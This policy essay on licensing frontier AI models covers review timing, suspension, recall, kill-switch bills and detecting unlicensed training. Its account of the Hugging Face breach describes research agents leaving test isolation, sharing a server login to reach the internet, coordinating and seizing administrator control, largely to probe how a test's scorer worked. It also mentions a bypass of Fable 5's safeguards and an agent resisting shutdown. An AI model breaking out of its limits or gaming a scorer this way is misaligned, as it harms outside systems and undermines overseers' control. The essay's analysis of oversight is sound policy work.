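An agency could instead set limits on things it can measure, such as scores on hacking tests or the share of staged attacks that a monitor misses. OpenAI proposed something similar on November 30, 2026. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models crossed agreed capability thresholds, and that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests locating the thresholds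 using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests.

Perplexity is easy to measure, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist sees problems with it. Laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. An agency could make figures easier to compare and verify by testing every model itself on the same secret text. It would still need a separate test for agents, because a model can become much better at hacking without becoming any better at predicting text.

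An applicant could also compare the system with what it replaces. Makers of self-driving cars often try to show that their cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Porter's developer could try to show that Porter breaks into carriers' accounts no more often than shipping clerks do. This would be a sensible standard for everyday misconduct, but it wouldn't help with harms that no clerk could cause.

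If the evidence is too weak for a broad license, the applicant can ask for a narrower one. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers of more capable systems may have to make their cases for specific applications instead of general release. Porter's developer might get permission for an agent that compares prices and books trucks with approved carriers but can't run its own programs. The developer could apply for the remaining permissions once it had a year of real jobs to show the examiners.

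## When approval is required and how long review takes

If Porter's developer gets a narrow license now and asks for a broader one next year, the agency will examine Porter at least twice. Congress has to decide when the first examination comes. It could require permission before a large training run, internal use by the developer's staff, release to selected customers, or general release, and again after a material change. Waiting would let the agency learn more about the model but give the model more time to do harm.

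| Permission needed | What the agency can know | Harm it comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Planned computation, security, and the record of earlier models | Very little from this model |
| Before internal use | How the model behaved in training, and some test results | Escapes and theft during training |
| Before limited release | Full tests of the model and its safeguards | Anything the model did while only the developer had it |
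| Before general release | What happened when selected customers used it | Accidents and misuse among those customers |
| After a material change | The old version's record, and tests of the new one | Harm from changes that nobody reported |

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, only a small number of employees used this model, and the company never meant to release it. A license for release would therefore not have covered it.

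GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran with fewer safeguards than the version customers use, so an agency that had licensed the public version would have approved a different configuration from the one used in the attack.

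OpenAI had switched off the safeguards to measure how well the models could hack and determine what protection a public release would need. A licensing agency would ask for the same measurements, so a license for release would require every applicant to run such tests before anyone had checked that the tests were safe.

The trouble had begun in training two months earlier. On May 12 an agent left a note on an internal software server, asking other agents for a file it couldn't find. By May 26 agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around then. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of the server, and took it offline. The response leaders did not understand how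 much the agents were communicating, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

An examiner who reviewed the project before training would have seen OpenAI's security plan but not the behavior, which became more common as training went on. The examiner might have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated shared one login to a server with internet access. They probably would not have found the flaws the agents exploited, since even the company that made the server software did not know about some of them.

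A rule that applied throughout training and testing would have had a better chance of preventing the breach. Suppose OpenAI had held a license for internal use that required it to stop a test and notify the agency whenever an agent got past its limits. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach. The staff on call saw the alert and misjudged it. The requirement would still have depended on them, but a legal duty to stop would have left less to their judgment.

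This account of the warnings comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrated on July 7 to July 13 and did not cover the earlier events in training. METR found that the agents joined the attack mostly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An examiner could ask about impossible tasks before a test begins, without knowing anything about the model.

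The breach was unusually serious, but The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

### The case against earlier permission

OpenAI began training several new research models in May and June alone. If each had needed a 30-day review before training, researchers would have spent much of the summer waiting to start experiments, most of them harmless. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the agency would have to rely on forecasts and on how earlier models behaved. It would refuse some safe projects and approve some dangerous ones, and developers would have no test results to use in contesting a refusal.

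I think the objection is strong against requiring separate permission for every model, but much weaker against licensing the place where the work happens.

American laboratories that keep anthrax or other listed pathogens already work this way. A laboratory registers with the federal government and inspectors visit it. After that, its scientists need separate approval only for a short list of especially risky experiments.

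An AI agency could likewise license a developer's training and testing systems, with conditions on how the developer isolates its agents, who watches them and when a test must stop. It could require separate permission for hacking tests with the safeguards off. Inspectors might still miss much, because OpenAI's restrictions varied between tasks and a visit would cover only some of them.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic would add a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture. The pause would give auditors time to examine a model before it influenced its successors. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, though, because a developer would probably run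 its hacking tests during the pause.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers such a check practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them. He also doubts that anyone has defined self-improvement clearly enough to regulate it. If an engineer uses a coding agent to tidy up training code, the agent has arguably helped build the next model.

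### How long the agency gets

President Trump's June order rules out a mandatory license but lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before limited release. It sets no second period before general release. The draft Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also proposed a review of up to 30 days by an industry-funded standards body. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would take part voluntarily at first. Later, a model would have to pass the review before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

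Drug companies wait much longer. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the ten months begin after a 60-day check of the application, so the company waits about a year. Clinical trials come before the application and usually take several years.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the most capable model held its lead for a median of about seven weeks. The table compares each period with that figure.

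| Review or pause | Length | Number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| Some industry officials' request | 14 days | 0.3 |
| June 2026 order, and Hassabis's plan | Up to 30 days | 0.6 |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Amodei's pause | 60 to 90 days | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Rejected May draft | Up to 90 days | 1.8 |
| Standard FDA review | 10 months | About 6 |

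A ten-month review for every licensed developer would delay all their releases without changing the order, so a model would not fall six places behind its licensed competitors. But each developer would be delayed relative to companies the law didn't cover, and customers would spend ten months with worse models. If only release needed a license, the developer could also keep using its newest model internally while outside researchers studied an old one.

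A very short review also has problems. METR's three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The transcripts, about 1,300 of them, were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They didn't learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. Investigating an attack is harder than a routine examination, but 14 days still looks short for reviewing an unfamiliar kind of agent.

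Although the review is voluntary, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* recommends that businesses using the models, such as the freight company, check how the wait might affect their plans.

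### Making review faster

An agency can shorten the final review by licensing in stages. It would approve the developer's security before training, its isolation of agents before testing, and its safeguards before release, so by the last stage the examiners would already know the company and most of the file.

The risk is that each approval makes the next refusal harder. A developer that has spent $2 billion on a model with the agency's permission will argue that it is too late to refuse. Reactor builders have faced the opposite problem. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never opened commercially, after state and county officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. US nuclear regulators now offer a combined license that settles most questions about operating a reactor before construction starts. An AI agency could not do the same, because nobody knows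 exactly what a model will be able to do until the developer has trained it.

Changes after approval need a faster route too. Since 2022, US law has let makers of medical devices, including medical software, submit a plan for future changes with the original application. The plan describes each change, the tests it must pass and how the maker will judge its effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Porter's developer could use such a plan to update the model every month, as long as Porter kept the same tools and passed the same tests.

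But small changes can add up. Suppose the plan allows each update to break into computers up to 10% more often than the version before it. After 12 monthly updates, the rate could be about three times the original (1.1¹²). The agency should therefore compare every update with the version it licensed. A developer could also tune its updates to pass the agreed tests, so the agency would need to replace some of the tests regularly.

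A change plan for AI should probably exclude major retraining. On July 19, agents running on another internal OpenAI model got into part of the company's network. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next public model, but OpenAI calls the two distinct because they had different post-training (the later training that shapes much of a model's behavior). By the same reasoning, new post-training could turn a licensed model into a distinct one that nobody has examined.

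Congress could also set a deadline after which an application is approved automatically if the agency hasn't decided, as the American AI Security Act does. This protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it gives them a reason to submit more documents than examiners can read in time. US merger law has a partial remedy. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before going ahead. If the government asks for more information, the wait extends until 30 days after the companies have answered. An AI agency with this power would not have to approve an application it hadn't finished reading, but it could keep asking questions just to gain time. Limiting it to one request per application would help prevent this.

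Sometimes even 30 days is too long, for example when a hospital is under attack and a new model could find the weakness first. While Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Microsoft and others joined a project to fix the flaws Mythos found, as Ball describes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. A licensing law could grant emergency permission for this kind of defensive use before the full review ends.

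The FDA's experience with emergency authorizations is mixed. In March 2020 it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID-19 on thin evidence, then withdrew the authorization in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work against the virus. In December it authorized Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the company applied.

Defensive use of AI poses a further difficulty, because finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it. An employee of a trusted partner, or a thief with the employee's password, could use the model to attack somebody else. Large banks and technology companies are easy to vet as partners, but smaller organizations may need the help more. The White House order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations that should get access to defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. An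 emergency permission could name its users, require records of their use of the model, and expire after 30 days unless the agency renews it. If the agency renewed it routinely, the developer would have little reason to finish the ordinary application.

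## Suspending, revoking and recalling

A 30-day emergency permission expires by itself, but an agency has to act to end an ordinary license early. Besides suspending or revoking the license, it may need to order a recall, because people may already be using the system. If the agency only stopped Porter's developer from signing up new customers, the freight company could keep running Porter.

### From a warning to an order

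Suppose a carrier notices that Porter has been guessing passwords on its website. A complete procedure would have seven steps.

1. The developer reports the incident to the agency by a fixed deadline. The carrier can report it too, in case the developer doesn't.
2. The agency examines the records and tries to reproduce the behavior.
3. It sends the developer a written notice of the facts and of the license condition it thinks the developer broke.
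4. The developer gets a chance to show that the agency is wrong or to fix the fault.
5. If it does neither, the agency issues an order, which can add a condition, suspend or revoke the license, or recall the model.
6. The developer appeals, preferably to somebody who did not issue the order.
7. The agency reinstates the license once the developer has done what the order required.

In an emergency the order comes before the notice and the chance to fix the fault.

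The Administrative Procedure Act already covers the third and fourth steps. Under Section 558(c), a federal agency can withdraw a license only if it has first given the holder written notice of the facts and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance." If a developer applies for renewal in time, the same section generally keeps the old license in force until the agency decides.

An agency can skip the warning if the license holder acted willfully. Some federal appeals courts count careless disregard of a legal duty as willful, while others require something closer to gross neglect. Under the first reading, a developer might lose its right to a warning if its staff saw a security alert and let a hacking test continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

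The other exception applies when "public health, interest, or safety" requires faster action. That could cover almost any dispute about a dangerous AI system, since safety is the reason for the license. Explosives regulation has a modest safeguard against overuse of the exceptions. *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule of ATF, the federal agency that licenses explosives dealers, gives a dealer 15 days to answer a notice. If ATF wants to rely on an exception, it has to say so in the notice. A law on AI licenses could also require the licensing agency to explain why the danger can't wait 15 days.

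### Emergency orders in aviation

The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate immediately, before any outside review, if it finds that a safety emergency requires it. The holder then has 48 hours to challenge that finding before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, which has five days to rule. If the board finds no emergency, the holder can keep flying while the appeal continues. If it agrees with the FAA, the order stays in force, but the board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of learning about the emergency.

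The closest precedent for suspending a model license is the grounding of the DC-10. On May 25, 1979, an engine fell off an American Airlines DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. On June 6 the FAA suspended the plane's type certificate, which grounded every DC-10 in the United States until July 13. Investigators traced the accident mainly to damage the airline's mechanics had done while servicing the engine, so the FAA had suspended approval of the design because of an operator's maintenance on one plane. The decision was still reasonable in June, when inspectors were finding damage on other DC-10s and nobody yet knew how widespread the problem was.

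### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners, who used it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. Three days later, the Commerce Department required an export license before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either version.

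Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this seems to have been the first time the US government forced a commercial AI product offline. The order had the effect of a recall, although it did not formally withdraw a license, because Anthropic hadn't needed one until the letter arrived.

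The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive reportedly warns the administration about Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | Commerce's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic shuts off both versions that night |
| June 18 | Four members of the House ask Commerce for its evidence and its criteria |
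| June 26 | Commerce lets more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, about 18 days after the shutdown |

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes part of the government's side, as told by David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI. Sacks says a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it imposed the export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

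Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. It also said that before the launch, testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a bypass that worked across many kinds of attack.

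Anthropic later conceded that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. But it found that every other model it tried, including small and old ones, could write the same demonstration. It also reported that the government's own testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If all this is right, shutting down Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. However, most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. Just Security, a website on national security law, pointed out soon after the shutdown that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

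The bypass may not have been the only concern. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that some Mythos partners were too close to China, a concern that a better filter on Fable 5 would not have addressed.

### What the shutdown showed

Both versions were off within hours of the letter, partly because fewer people were involved in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He insisted that the decision rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call."

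Anthropic may have had some warning. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports an official's claim that the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release. But Anthropic reported that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Section 558(c) would normally require the facts in writing, though it didn't apply here because Congress has exempted export controls from it. It is also disputed whether export law authorized the order at all.

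It was also unclear what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. On June 12 the official said they would stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which Anthropic could not do. Commerce eventually lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter and made several promises. The filter stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The promises included early government access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these would make sensible license conditions, but Anthropic accepted them in private talks while its best product was off the market, and they did not bind its competitors.

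Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House had noticed the problem by June 18. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the flaw, what would persuade Commerce to restore access, how long that would take, and who would decide. A licensing law should settle all of these questions in advance.

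The order did a lot of harm beyond its target. It restricted foreigners, but Americans lost the models too. Organizations using Mythos 5 to protect their software had to stop for two weeks, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened allies' cyber defenses. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government.

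A narrower order might have avoided much of this. When the new filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On June 12, Commerce could have asked Anthropic to send every request about computer security to the older model and keep Fable 5 running for everything else. Anthropic might have needed a few days to build this, but far fewer people would have lost Fable 5 for the full 18 days.

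The repair took about as long as the 15 days explosives dealers get to answer a notice. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic believes, the company could have fixed it under the ordinary procedure while the model stayed on sale, but two weeks of public access would have been far too long if Sacks was right about the cyber weapon. An outside reviewer with a five-day deadline, like the NTSB, could have determined which of them was right before most of the damage was done.

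The shutdown also changed how other companies behaved, or at least how the government expected them to behave. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. When a congressman asked how he could make the next laboratory cooperate with a voluntary program, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal." Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that he feared companies would stop investing if they thought any new model could be treated the same way.

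### What a recall can reach

Anthropic could obey within hours because it controlled the computers that ran the model. A recall gets harder as copies of the weights spread.

| Where the model runs | Who has to act | What a recall achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Everyone loses access within hours |
| A cloud partner's servers | The developer and every partner that controls a copy | The same, once the last partner complies |
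| A customer's own machines | Every customer | Copies disappear as customers delete them, and somebody has to check |
| Anywhere, because the developer published the weights | Everyone with a copy | Official downloads and commercial hosting stop, but existing copies keep working |

A license should list every company that can switch the model off, because an order addressed only to the developer might leave a copy running at a cloud company. Anthropic, for example, also offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in July it restored Fable 5 on its own services before restoring the cloud versions. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a later model, distinguishes versions on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages from those that Google manages.

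A bank or an army may insist on running a model on its own computers. Recalling the model then requires the customer to act, just as a car recall requires the owner to act. US regulators have estimated that owners leave about a quarter of recalled vehicles unrepaired, and model recalls may be harder to complete because files are much easier to copy than cars. The developer could encrypt the weights and supply a key that expires every month unless the developer renews it. That would make a recall nearly automatic, provided the customer can't extract the weights after unlocking them. But customers often want their own copy so that they can work offline and without anyone else's permission, and they will object to an expiring key.

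Revoking a license has little effect once a model's weights are published, so the agency's main decision comes before publication. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that export controls have the same limit.

Even a perfect recall doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If Porter wrote a program to deal with a carrier's new website, the program will keep running on the freight company's computer after the model is gone. Porter may also have opened accounts or given instructions to other firms' agents. A recall should therefore come with a list of what the agent left behind, which the freight company can produce only if it kept records.

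### Users and unfinished work

A company that has replaced its shipping clerks with Porter can't quickly rehire them. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this worry for businesses generally. The obvious remedy is to switch to an older version of the model. Anthropic's customers could do this in June because the order covered only the company's two newest models.

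The developer must keep the older version running and licensed, though, and the freight company should already have tested Porter on it. An older model will probably make more mistakes, and its safeguards may be easier to get around. It might also share the fault if both models came from the same training. An agency could require applicants to name a fallback and show that it passes the current tests.

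An agent may have work in progress when a regulator orders it shut down. If the developer cuts it off after it has booked a truck but before it has paid, the carrier may cancel and leave a load of vaccines in a warehouse. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, it let planes already in the air continue to their destinations. An order against an agent could similarly bar new tasks at once but allow an hour or two to finish old ones.

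Whether that is safe depends on the fault. In June the worry was that people might misuse Fable 5, so letting a shipping agent pay an invoice would have done no harm. But if Porter itself is breaking into carriers' computers, it could make thousands more attempts in an extra hour. The developer should then stop it immediately and give a person a record of every unfinished job.

Porter reads the freight company's email, so it might read the shutdown notice before any person does. An agency worried that an agent will resist being switched off should therefore warn the agent's users by telephone.

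### The AI Kill Switch Act

Some of these duties appear in the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill would not create a license, but a licensing law could make its duties conditions of a license.

It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computation to develop, if the company that offers them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend a single account or a suspicious pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely.

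The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. These provisions are the most useful part of the bill, because a company that has built only an on-off switch can't obey a narrower order.

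A company would have 15 days to report a serious incident, which is generous given that Commerce shut down Fable 5 three days after its release. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has happened, the Secretary can order a proportionate response. The company must then preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify that confirmation. Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, but it also leaves a dangerous file that somebody could steal.

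The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary has five days to answer, the same periods as in aviation. But the petition goes back to the official who issued the order, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the petition fails. The company can still ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting it.

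| Emergency power | Warning first? | Who hears the first challenge | Deadline | When the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA order | No | NTSB | 5 days on the emergency, 60 on the whole appeal | When the FAA lifts it or the board overturns it |
| Commerce's June letter | Disputed | Commerce | None fixed | When Commerce chose |
| FRONTIER Act | Usually | Secretary of Commerce | 30 days from the request | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order, unless renewed |
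| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Secretary of Homeland Security | 5 days | No date set |

The penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day. A company at the minimum of $500 million in annual sales takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not afford to disobey for long. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to comply, although the Attorney General could also take it to court.

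The list of incidents is both too broad and too narrow. It includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage, sabotaging a shutdown, and hiding something from a monitor. It also includes a system pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that would cover Porter booking the fastest truck after somebody asked for the cheapest, although the response would have to be proportionate.

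Yet the bill probably would not have allowed the June shutdown, because a flaw that outsiders might exploit is not on the list. It also may not cover the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the breach began. The department could answer that the bill defines testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

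At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, had also backed a requirement to keep a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

### When a flaw should cost a license

An agency usually has to decide about a suspension before it knows how bad the flaw is. Call the chance that the flaw is serious *q*, the harm it would then do each day *h*, and the daily loss to users from a shutdown *c*. Suspending is worthwhile while

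qh > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown costs users $50 million a day and a serious flaw would do $500 million of harm a day. If the agency first estimates a 20% chance of such a flaw, the expected harm is $100 million a day and it should suspend. If tests five days later show that the bypass reveals little of use to an attacker, and the estimate falls to 2%, the expected harm is $10 million a day and the agency should lift the order. An order that expires unless officials make a new finding forces them to repeat this calculation, which they could put off if the order had no end date.

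The value of *h* depends on what attackers could do without the model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests for restricting a model. Under the first, which Anthropic's defense relied on, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough, even if many other models have it.

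Counting only the added risk makes sense for a single model but works poorly when several share a weakness. If five developers sell models that are equally easy to misuse, none adds much risk beyond the other four, so the agency could never suspend any of them. The second approach avoids this problem and is easier for an agency with few experts to apply. It also lets the agency act before a capability has spread too far to contain, but it would expose nearly every frontier model to suspension. A law could combine the two by letting the agency suspend one model for the risk it adds and requiring it to treat all the models alike when they share a weakness.

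No law should require safeguards that nobody can get around. Anthropic doubts that any developer can build them today, and Reddie agrees that the standard is unattainable. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and attackers share the methods that work.

If the license required perfect safeguards, every developer would break its terms on the first day. The agency could then suspend any company it chose and cite a real violation each time. The right to a warning would be worthless, because no developer could comply after receiving one. An appeal would not help much either, since the board or judge would find that the violation had happened.

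This matters more when a government has a quarrel with a company. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts don't prove the June order was a punishment, but a rule that applied the same test to every developer would have made that suspicion easier to check.

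A better condition would depend on how serious a bypass is. After the shutdown, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a severity scale. Under Anthropic's proposal, a bypass scores higher if it lets an attacker do much more than existing tools allow, works for many kinds of attack, takes little skill to turn into a real attack, and is easy to find. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests were fair.

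The companies would write the test that decides when they lose their licenses, so the agency should set the score that triggers a suspension and have its own staff do the scoring. The scale also covers only misuse by people, so the license for an agent like Porter would need a second measure of how often the agent exceeds its permissions without anybody tricking it.

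## Unlicensed, open-weight and foreign models

A licensing law also has to deal with models that an agency can't stop by suspending a license. Some developers will never apply for one, some will publish their weights and lose control of them, and some work in countries where the agency has no power.

### How a regulator would find out

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and several months, so it's hard to do without leaving traces.

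| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does US law require it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Runs by companies that obey the law | Companies that lie or stay below the threshold | No |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Large rented clusters and who is behind them | Companies that own their chips or split a run among several clouds | Only for some foreign data centers |
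| Chip records | Who bought enough chips for a large run | Smuggled chips, and what a known owner does with its chips | For exports only |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false reports | Small loyal teams and most foreign ones | No, but California protects some who speak up |
| Inspection | What a known cluster is running | Sites the agency hasn't heard of | No |

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes, but it requires developers to publish safety documents, not to announce a run. A reporting rule would help even if a dishonest company ignored it, because a prosecutor could punish the company for hiding the run without having to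 prove that the model was dangerous.

Customer checks by cloud companies could catch a developer that rents its chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large training runs, but it didn't finish the rule before Biden left office.

Commerce has since gone further in regulating access to computing abroad than at home. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that will rent a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Suppliers must keep records of how the data center checks its customers, and an operator's refusal to answer questions counts as a red flag, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote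 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centers already renting out that much computing power have 90 days to get a license.

The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so no company could train a model that large while staying under the limit. But in less than six months, the same chips could perform the 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates it took to train DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong Chinese model from December 2025.

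The rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The House passed such a bill, but it hasn't become law. The rule also doesn't cover an American startup that rents chips in Virginia, so it wouldn't help find an unlicensed developer in the United States.

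Tracing chips through sales records has been slow. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary was complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict the company, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). A Senate proposal would have Commerce track where chips end up. Aguirre wants limits built into the chips. This might be practical because so few companies make them, but it would not affect chips already in use.

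Whistleblowers can reveal what these records don't, such as a training run that a company has labeled as something else. California protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, and a 2025 bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect such employees nationwide. Congress could also pay them. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, and with the fine of $1 million a day in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, an employee who exposed a run that had lasted 100 days would get at least $10 million.

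Inspectors have to know where the data centers are. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws more than 100 megawatts, which the local utility will notice, but 750 H100s draw about as much as a large office building. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and an American agency could ask for the same.

Unlicensed use is much harder to detect than unlicensed training. If the freight company downloaded a model and ran Porter on its own server, the agency would probably learn about it only from an employee, or from a carrier whose website Porter had broken into.

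### What cheaper training does to detection

Most of these methods look for large amounts of computation, so the same gains in efficiency that make a license threshold go out of date also weaken detection. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation required for a given level of ability halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If a model takes *C* operations to train today and the halving time is *h* months, then after *t* months an equally good model takes

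C × 2^(−t/h)

The table shows how long a model that needs a license today would take to fall below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

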